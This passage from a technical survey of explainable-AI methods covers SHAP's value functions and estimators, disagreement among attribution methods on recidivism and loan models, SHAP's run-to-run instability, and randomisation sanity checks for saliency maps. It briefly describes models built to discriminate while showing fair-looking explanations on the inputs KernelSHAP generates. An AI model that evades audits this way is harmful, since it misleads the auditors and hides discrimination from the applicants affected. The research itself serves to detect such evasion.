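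A simpler option is to fill in the unknown features from a single baseline. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting scores can be arbitrary, using a linear model that includes gender. If the data code men as 0, a baseline of all zeros gives a man's gender a score of 0. If the data code men as 1 and the model changes to match, the same baseline gives a score of −10, although the model's prediction for him is the same. The marginal version of SHAP removes this problem by averaging over many baselines drawn from the data.

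### Getting round the exponential cost

Every feature is either in a coalition or not, so n features form 2ⁿ coalitions, which is more than a billion for 30 features. With 100 background cases, the marginal version would need more than 100 billion model runs to explain one decision. A different value function does not generally help. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the conditional, marginal and baseline versions are all intractable for a range of neural networks.

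KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of coalitions. It then fits a linear function with one on-off variable per feature, as LIME does, and gives a coalition of s features the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of ¼ and a coalition of two gets ⅛. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a random sample they are estimates, and they vary from run to run.

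DeepSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the neural network's structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that passes the difference between an output and a reference output back through the layers. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), DeepSHAP needs only one backward pass for each background case and averages the results. This is fast, but assigning credit layer by layer can give different scores from assigning it once for the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show this by analogy with the product x₁x₂x₃, using an input of three ones and a baseline of zeros. The scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if a network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it first multiplies x₂ by x₃. Both networks compute the same function, whose Shapley values are ⅓ each.

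TreeSHAP is an efficient exact method for models built from decision trees. Reaching a leaf depends only on the features along the path to it, so the algorithm can track the share of coalitions that lead there instead of listing them all. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) uses this to reduce the running time from the order of TL2ⁿ to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves, D the depth and n the number of features. With 30 features and trees six levels deep, this replaces a factor of about a billion with 36. Users still have to choose between a marginal value function and one that follows the training data down the branches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different scores whenever features are correlated.

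Neural networks have no such shortcut, which also makes it hard to check how accurate the estimates are. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) begins to address this with techniques for proving properties of networks. Its algorithm puts all coalitions into one group and computes the least and the most that a feature could add to any of them. It then splits the group by whether another feature is present, and repeats. The bounds converge to the exact score, immediately for a linear model but after exponentially many steps in the worst case. A reviewer may be able to stop earlier, because once both bounds are above zero the score must be positive, though only for the chosen value function.

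### Two features that always agree

The effect of the value function is clearest when two features carry the same information. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first feature, so f = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two features' SHAP values must add up to ½.

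| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Under the conditional value function, knowing that x₂ is 1 also tells us that x₁ is 1, so whichever feature becomes known first raises the expected output by ½. Each feature comes first in half of the orders. Under the marginal value function, the software holds x₂ at 1 but fills in x₁ from the background data, where x₁ is 1 only half the time, so knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output.

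The conditional scores satisfy the dummy axiom even though x₂ gets credit from a model that ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the axioms apply to v, not f, and x₂ does contribute to v. The theorem therefore guarantees a unique answer for each value function without favouring any of them. They also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method still gave the other seven non-zero scores. They point out that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data would give all ten features identical scores, because every value would then be unique to one patient, and whichever feature became known first would identify the patient.

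Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. x₁ and x₂ may have a common cause in the world, but in the program one can set x₂ to any value without changing x₁, and the output depends only on what was entered. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it and let the others vary as they usually do, as the marginal value function does. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

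This argument has a price. To compute v({1}), the software has to run the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs. That is harmless for f = x₁, where the formula settles the answer, but a trained network has seen no such cases and its output there may be little more than an accident. Suppose that a network agrees with f on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but returns a for (1, 0) and b for (0, 1). The marginal score of x₂ is then

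¼ + (b − a)/4.

With a = 1 and b = 0 this is 0, as in the table. With a = 0 and b = 1 it is ½, and with a = 5 and b = 0 it is −1. For any real person, all three networks give the same output.

Impossible inputs are common because many datasets contain features computed from other features. If a lender records income, debt and the ratio between them, filling in the ratio from another applicant will usually contradict the other two. Impossible inputs can also be used to deceive. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair. Avoiding impossible inputs with the conditional value function requires a separate model of how the features are related, which is why Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions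 a "catch-22".

### When the unused feature is a protected trait

Now let x₁ record whether an applicant lives in a certain district, x₂ whether they belong to an ethnic minority, and f be a risk score that uses only the district. Take the extreme case where all the minority applicants live in the district and nobody else does. The marginal SHAP value for ethnicity is 0 and the conditional one is ¼, and a lender could defend either as correct.

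The zero correctly indicates that the model does not use the ethnicity field. But a reader would be seriously mistaken to conclude that ethnicity has no bearing on the results, because every minority applicant gets a risk score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The conditional score of ¼ reflects that link, but Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it may lead a reader to conclude that the model is sensitive to a trait it ignores. The ¼ also does not measure the disadvantage, which is the gap of 1 between the two groups. An auditor can find that gap by comparing the groups' average outputs, without an attribution method.

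The conditional score also depends on how many related features the lender lists. If the data contain a third feature that always equals the other two, the score for ethnicity falls from ¼ to ⅙. With ten such features in total, it falls to 1/20. Kumar and colleagues similarly point out that two fairness audits of the same function will produce different figures if only one counts a sensitive feature's perfectly correlated stand-in as a separate feature.

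Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, which never gives credit to an unused feature and can be adapted to the reader. For a refused applicant, they suggest one that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change. Only features the applicant can change, such as education, can then receive credit, which is sensible if the purpose is recourse. This baseline would be a poor choice for detecting discrimination, because the applicant's age and ethnicity would score zero however heavily the model relies on them.

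### The zero-score model

Correlated features are not the only source of trouble. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss a model with two independent features, for which the conditional and marginal versions agree. Each feature is 0 or 1, all four inputs are equally likely, and the outputs are

f(1, 0) = f(1, 1) = 1, f(0, 1) = 3/2, f(0, 0) = −1/2.

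For the input (1, 1), feature 1 decides the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, regardless of feature 2. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of ¼.

To see why, start from the average output, which is ¾. Learning that feature 1 is 1 raises the expected output to 1, a gain of ¼. Learning first that feature 2 is 1 raises it to 5/4, the average of 1 and 3/2, and feature 1 then brings it back down to 1, a loss of ¼. The two orders count equally:

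φ₁ = ½ × (1 − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = ⅛ − ⅛ = 0,

φ₂ = ½ × (5/4 − ¾) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼.

The scores add up to ¼, the difference between the output and the average, so completeness holds. Marginal SHAP is an average over baselines, so one can also split it into separate comparisons of the input with each of the four possible cases.

| Compared with | Output of that case | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Total |
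|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −½ | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| (0, 1) | 1½ | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ¾ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

Feature 1 affects the output in both comparisons where it differs, raising it in one and lowering it in the other. These two effects sum to zero, so a reader who sees only the last row cannot tell feature 1 from a feature that does nothing.

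The score is exactly zero only for carefully chosen numbers, but the ranking is wrong for a range of values. If f(0, 1) is c instead of 3/2, feature 1 scores (4.5 − 3c)/8 and feature 2 scores (0.5 + c)/8. Feature 2 has the larger absolute score for every c between 1 and 2.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by two of the same three researchers, had already proved that such reversals occur for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a version with real-valued features and an output that changes continuously. These results show that the problem can arise, but not how often it does in models people use.

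### Two readings of the zero

Létoffé and colleagues consider the score misleading, a term they use when a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant feature gets any other score. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed without losing sufficiency. Here the only such set is {1}, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some coalitions should not count.

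The proposed remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. It sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. In the example, adding feature 1 to any coalition makes it sufficient, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) propose VARSHAP, which uses another value function. It measures how much knowing a feature reduces the variance of the output. They compute this in a small neighbourhood of the case, because SHAP's scores can change when the model changes far from that case. Applied instead to the four inputs of the example, this measure gives 5/16 for feature 1 and ¼ for feature 2. All three sets of scores in the table satisfy the Shapley axioms.

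| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output (SHAP) | 0 | ¼ |
| Reduction in variance | 5/16 | ¼ |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 |

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to find sufficient reasons. Lundberg and Lee present the scores as accounting for the difference between the average output and the actual one, and the calculation above divides up that difference correctly. Janzing and colleagues make a related point about f = x₁ + x₂, where the feature further from its own average gets the larger score. They find this reasonable because that feature does more to move the output away from its average. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid explanations, the first concerned with average effects around a case and the second with the case in isolation.

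The reply is mathematically sound, and "fundamentally flawed" is too strong for a formula that computes what it is defined to compute. Still, Lundberg and Lee also call each score an "importance value", and few readers will take an importance of zero to mean that two effects cancel out. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP computes but relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. They add that the average may be a strange basis for comparison, since there may be no case that has it. In the example, no input produces the average of ¾.

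The logic-based alternative also has drawbacks. Its scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against someone. They also don't reflect how much each feature contributes. In the savings model from the background section, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, keeping the output exactly the same requires fixing both investments, so each scores ½ whether it holds a hundred dollars or a hundred thousand. One can allow the output to vary within a tolerance, but then the scores depend on the tolerance.

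For complex models, proving that a set is sufficient for every possible input takes too long, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only on a sample, which may be the training data. This brings back the problem with correlated features. If the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), then x₂ = 1 is sufficient for f = x₁ to return 1, and x₂ gets half the credit even though f doesn't use it.

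Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on eleven datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top-ranked features. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated, which overlooks the higher overlap on the simpler datasets. Disagreement between two methods that measure different things also does not show which one a person should rely on.

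For someone affected by a decision, that depends on what they want to do with the scores. If they want recourse, even the sign of a score can mislead them, as Kumar and colleagues show with f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output and a SHAP score of +2. The positive score might encourage them to raise x, but this would lower the output.

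The zero score could do more harm when someone wants to contest a decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants with an output of at least 1.2 and refuses an applicant with the input (1, 1), whose output is 1. The SHAP scores are 0 and +¼, so nothing seems to have counted against the applicant. But if the lender recorded feature 1 wrongly and its true value is 0, the correct output is 3/2 and the lender should have approved the loan. An applicant who trusted the scores would have no reason to check that entry, but rerunning the model with feature 1 set to 0 would show that the decision depended on it.

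## One decision, conflicting explanations: six methods on a recidivism model, and SHAP run twice on a loan

The two-input network from the LRP section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is small enough to compare several methods by hand. For the input (2, 1) its output is 5. The basic rule, LRP-0, gave x₁ and x₂ scores of 6 and −1, and the positive-only rule gave 4 and 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values need a baseline. Zero for both inputs is a natural choice because the network then returns 0, so the scores from every method add up to 5.

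Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Since x₁ is larger than x₂ all along this line, both neurons stay active and the gradient stays at (3, −1). The scores are therefore 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, the same as for LRP-0.

The Shapley calculation needs the output for every coalition. This is 0 for (0, 0), 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 for (2, 0), 1 + 0 = 1 for (0, 1) and 5 for (2, 1). If x₁ comes first, it adds 6 and x₂ then takes away 1. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 4. The averages are

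φ₁ = ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, φ₂ = ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP, positive-only | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Depending on the method, x₂ lowered the output, raised it or made no difference. All of the calculations are correct. The score of −1 is the effect of x₂ when x₁ is 2. If x₁ were zero, x₂ would raise the output from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value averages these two effects. The positive-only rule leaves out negative contributions.

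### Disagreement on real models

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of such conflicts. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

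All but one of the interviewees thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that explanations A and B have in common:

|topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k.

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both position and sign match. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation between −1 and 1, and the other is the share of feature pairs that come in the same order in both explanations.

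A single measure of agreement can miss a conflict. In the small network, both LRP rules give x₁ the larger score, so their feature agreement, rank agreement and rank correlation are all perfect. But the rules give x₂ opposite signs, which lowers only the two measures that include signs, both to ½.

The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their four datasets came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American judges use to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The dataset describes 4,937 defendants by seven features, including age, race and number of earlier offences. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the tool's rating of high or low risk, and it matched that rating in 84% of test cases. Seven features form only 128 coalitions, so KernelSHAP could use all of them.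 For the other sampling-based methods, the researchers took enough samples that more would have made little difference.

The methods still disagreed. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for a number of defendants, meaning features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but this is weak evidence of consistency because the researchers compared the top five features out of only seven. Two random lists would agree on about 71% of their top five on average, and no two lists could agree on less than 60%.

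A logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, was exactly as accurate as the network on COMPAS. The methods disagreed about it about as much as they did about the network, or less. They disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features, possibly because more features can be ranked in more ways.

The third dataset consisted of news articles, which a network sorted by topic. The features were words, and the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both explanations.

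The results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and there was almost no correlation (0.001) between the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Ranking every pixel is a severe test, since two heatmaps can highlight the same object and still order its pixels differently. Even so, the pixel-level detail in one of these heatmaps would not match the detail from another standard method.

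### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when explanations conflict. They showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked them to assume that its prediction of high risk was correct. For each pair of methods, they had chosen the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, participants said in 68% of responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

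Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements they saw that involved it, but chose gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In a further 23%, participants said in effect that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data. Few of these reasons concerned whether the explanation was true of this network.

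Intuition is a particularly poor guide for finding faults. The heatmap that put a horse classifier's relevance on a source tag was valuable because it was surprising, and a data scientist who trusted whichever heatmap looked more sensible might have discarded it. One participant did take an odd explanation seriously. When gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, the participant thought this might point to biased data.

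Fourteen participants had also encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as ease of use or good documentation, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The group is small, but its members use explanation methods professionally. A loan applicant or judge would be in a weaker position to choose.

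### Why the methods differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a common account of eight methods, including all six in the COMPAS comparison. Each method fits a simple linear model g to the network f around an input x₀. It does this by minimising the average mismatch

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how far f and g differ on the changed input. The methods vary in the changes they make, which define a neighbourhood of x₀, and in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes.

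| Method | Where it compares f and g | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | immediately around the input | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | at random points around the input | slopes |
| Gradient × input | at the very end of the line from zero to the input | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | along the whole line from zero to the input | slopes |
| LIME | on copies with features switched off, nearest copies weighted most | outputs |
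| KernelSHAP | on copies with features switched off, weighted by the Shapley formula | outputs |

This fits the pattern on COMPAS. The gradient and SmoothGrad work with random points around the input, whereas gradient times input and integrated gradients work along a line from the input to zero. Methods agreed within each group but not across groups.

The small network shows why the neighbourhood matters. Its output is 3x₁ − x₂ everywhere on the line from zero to (2, 1), so integrated gradients describes it exactly there. But the Shapley calculation also uses the point (0, 1), where the second neuron is off and the network returns 1, while the formula gives −1. KernelSHAP's scores of 5 and 0 are a compromise. They imply outputs of 5 for (2, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), both too low by 1.

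Han and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. No matter how well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error any linear model could achieve over all inputs. The problem disappears if the network is linear, because d is then zero, but if the network is far from linear, it is futile to look for the best explanation until someone has specified the neighbourhood.

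Their rule for choosing a method starts from the linear case, where the model is already as simple as the explanation, so the explanation should recover it exactly. This is a reasonable check, but it favours methods that return the model's weights. For the savings model from the background section, an investor who wants to know where the existing capital came from needs the contributions instead. Passing the check on a linear model also does not determine which neighbourhood is appropriate for a nonlinear one. The framework does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

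The methods measure different things, so much of their disagreement on COMPAS is not a real conflict. The gradient and integrated gradients can rank features differently without contradiction, just as the weights and the contributions do in the savings model. One participant in the COMPAS study gave this reason for preferring one method for comparisons with a baseline and another for the model's local behaviour.

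The reply is less convincing for the four results on the small network. They divide the same 5 points, and in a report each would carry the same label, "contribution of x₂". Readers could tell them apart only if they knew which changes to the input each method considered, or how it treated negative contributions. The interviewees who ran several methods on one prediction hoped for consistent answers to a single question. If the methods answer different questions, someone has to decide, before seeing the results, which question matters. A lender that decides afterwards can publish whichever explanation gives the applicant's postcode the lowest score.

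### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another response is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to predict well and, at the same time, to make two explanation methods agree. The quantity they minimised was, in outline,

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the balance. They measured disagreement by how poorly the gradient correlated with integrated gradients, using both the scores and their ranks. The gradient equals its own average along the line to the baseline if it is constant there, so they expected this to push the network towards a linear function.

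On a California house-price dataset, with λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on new data. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity dataset, increasing agreement reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets the researchers tested.

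Explanations could also agree by becoming equally uninformative. To test for this, the researchers added random features that could not help with the prediction. LIME ranked at least one of them among the top five features in 11.8% of cases for the ordinary electricity model and 9.1% for the one trained for agreement. With SmoothGrad on a marketing dataset, the figure dropped from 43.1% to under 1%. Training for agreement also made the networks more linear, as expected. But when the researchers made other networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved, so linearity alone does not explain the gain.

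The random features rule out one kind of failure, but they do not establish that the agreed ranking of the useful features is right. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable, and they did not test whether it helps people make better judgements. If two methods agree on an ordinary model, one can serve as a partial check on the other, but their agreement is weaker evidence once the developer has trained the model to produce it. Retraining also cannot help someone the old model has already refused, because the new model may compute its decisions differently.

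### SHAP run twice on one loan

Explanations can conflict even when the method, the model and the applicant stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, trained a neural network on German Credit and ran KernelSHAP five times on applicant 187, whom the network rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run the three most important features were credit amount, number of existing loans and loan duration. In another, none of these were in the top three, which were savings, checking account status and credit history.

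| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 runs |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 runs |
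| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 runs |

An applicant who saw only the first run might pay off an existing loan before applying again, although that feature scored 0.004 in the median run. This case is extreme. For the median applicant in this dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The scores change between runs because SHAP relies on sampling. Each run drew 100 background cases, a number SHAP's tutorials often use, to fill in the features it treats as unknown. With German Credit's 16 features, each run also used only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions, or subsets of features. A different background slightly changes the value function from which SHAP computes the Shapley values.

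Hwang and colleagues used two seeds, numbers that set a program's random choices, to separate variation in the explainer from the effect of retraining the model. One seed was for training the model and the other for drawing the background. Changing only the background seed shows how much the explainer varies, and changing only the training seed shows the effect of retraining. The separation is imperfect because the software gave them no reliable control over which coalitions it sampled.

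Five runs make ten pairs to compare for each person. The researchers measured the distance between the two lists of scores and, separately, how much the top three features changed:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the two sets of three. This is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. A third measure compared the full rankings, giving most weight to the top. To judge whether a distance was large, they simulated random variation around a common ranking, and random ways of dividing up a total score. For the top three, the resulting threshold was so low that any change in the set exceeded it.

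They tested five kinds of model on four datasets: German Credit, diabetes data from 392 patients, census income data on about 46,000 people, and Give Me Some Credit, which records whether each of 45,000 borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. For the same kind of network as in the loan example, with the model fixed, the top three features changed in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on diabetes, 24% on income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The distance between the scores almost never exceeded its threshold, so a developer who checked only that distance would have called the explanations stable.

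On German Credit, many of these changes are arguably harmless, because the most important feature differed in only 4.4% of comparisons. Swapping the third and fourth features matters little if their scores are nearly equal. On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons, and for about two thirds of the borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. A lender that gives the borrower a single main reason would often give a different one after a rerun.

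On the two small datasets, where there is less data to constrain the network, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. Rerunning SHAP had more effect on the two large ones. Explanations generally varied more for predictions close to 50%, but on Give Me Some Credit, several models' explanations varied as much or more for predictions close to 0% or 100%.

### Remedies for unstable SHAP scores

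The most direct remedy is a larger background. SHAP averages over the background cases, so the random error should shrink roughly with the square root of their number, and going from 100 to 1,600 cases should cut it to about a quarter. On Give Me Some Credit, that increase reduced changes in the top three from 49% to 19%. On diabetes, the researchers could use all 313 training cases and every coalition, and the variation practically vanished. On German Credit, even the full background left changes in 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, because the software still had to sample coalitions.

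Compress then explain, a technique that chooses the 100 cases so that together they resemble the whole dataset, helped less. It reduced changes in the top feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%, but slightly increased them on the two small datasets. The researchers also tried the conditional value function on the diabetes dataset, where it reduced such changes from 7.1% to 5.2% for one network and from 9.0% to 5.8% for another.

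K-means clustering, which replaces the data with 100 typical profiles, made the runs much more alike, but their explanations often differed from the one SHAP gives with the full training data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from that reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons with k-means profiles and 6% with randomly chosen cases. A lender could also give an applicant the same list every time by always using the same seed, but the list would be no closer to the full-data result.

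Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs, with the range of each feature's score and rank, instead of a single list. They note that one run explaining the predictions for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs take five times as long. That is a burden for a lender that explains every decision. But each run takes roughly ten seconds per borrower, so computing time is a weak excuse for not repeating the calculation when one person disputes a decision.

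### Retraining on correlated features

More computation cannot remove the variation that comes from retraining, because the models themselves differ. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if training can produce one model that relies more on the first of two correlated features and another that relies more on the second. They call a ranking faithful if it orders features as the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (Completeness in the sense of scores that add up is a separate property.)

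The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the features are income and the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for every model, including one that relies more on the debt ratio, so it is not faithful to that model. The researchers also checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

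The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem matters only as far as its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever correlated features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and has no built-in preference between them. Each feature should then rank above the other half the time. They trained 50 models made of decision trees on a breast cancer dataset and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons. Part of the instability came from using different data splits. With training and test data fixed, the number of pairs that changed places more than 10% of the time fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

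Neural networks were even less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs unstable across 20 networks. When the researchers kept one network and reran KernelSHAP with different backgrounds of 50 cases, only 47 pairs were unstable. The dataset has just 569 samples, so this fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that retraining matters more than resampling when data are scarce.

These rankings summarise whole models, but individual explanations can change too. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43.2% of refused applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Real data may produce less instability. A set of 32,581 Lending Club loans had three pairs of correlated features but showed no instability. The applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, so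 every model ranked it higher. Correlation makes explanations unstable only if the features are also similarly important.

The researchers propose averaging the SHAP scores of many models and reporting a tie where the order is unsettled. In their simulations, averaging 25 models brought changes in order below 1%. On the breast cancer data, the two measurements of tumour size still swapped order in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but only 50 models existed, so there was no different set of 50 to compare.

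An average over many models is also less useful to a refused applicant than to a scientist who wants to know what matters in the data. It can show that income and the debt ratio are interchangeable for models of this kind, but the lender used one model, which may have relied almost entirely on the debt ratio. The applicant needs an explanation faithful to that model, even if a retrained model would have given a different explanation.

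## Randomised networks: testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

The true reasons for a large network's output are unknown, so nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with them. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. An odd heatmap may therefore mean that the method failed, or that the network really depends on something odd, as the horse classifier depended on a source tag.

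Researchers have had to settle for testing properties that a faithful explanation must have. One of the most basic is that the explanation should change when the model does.

### Destroying what a network has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They started at the output and worked back towards the input in 17 steps, recomputing the heatmaps after each one, until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They also tested smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

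The heatmaps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backprop hardly did. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which gives attractive, sharply outlined pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM heatmap, failed in the same way.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture.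 The bright areas of such a heatmap may therefore mostly reflect the photograph rather than the model.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks performed no better than chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit's shape was also still visible in the integrated gradients maps. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, although the network has learned nothing about what digits look like.

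Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so an edge detector's output can also seem to explain the classification.

### Why positive-only rules lose the upper layers

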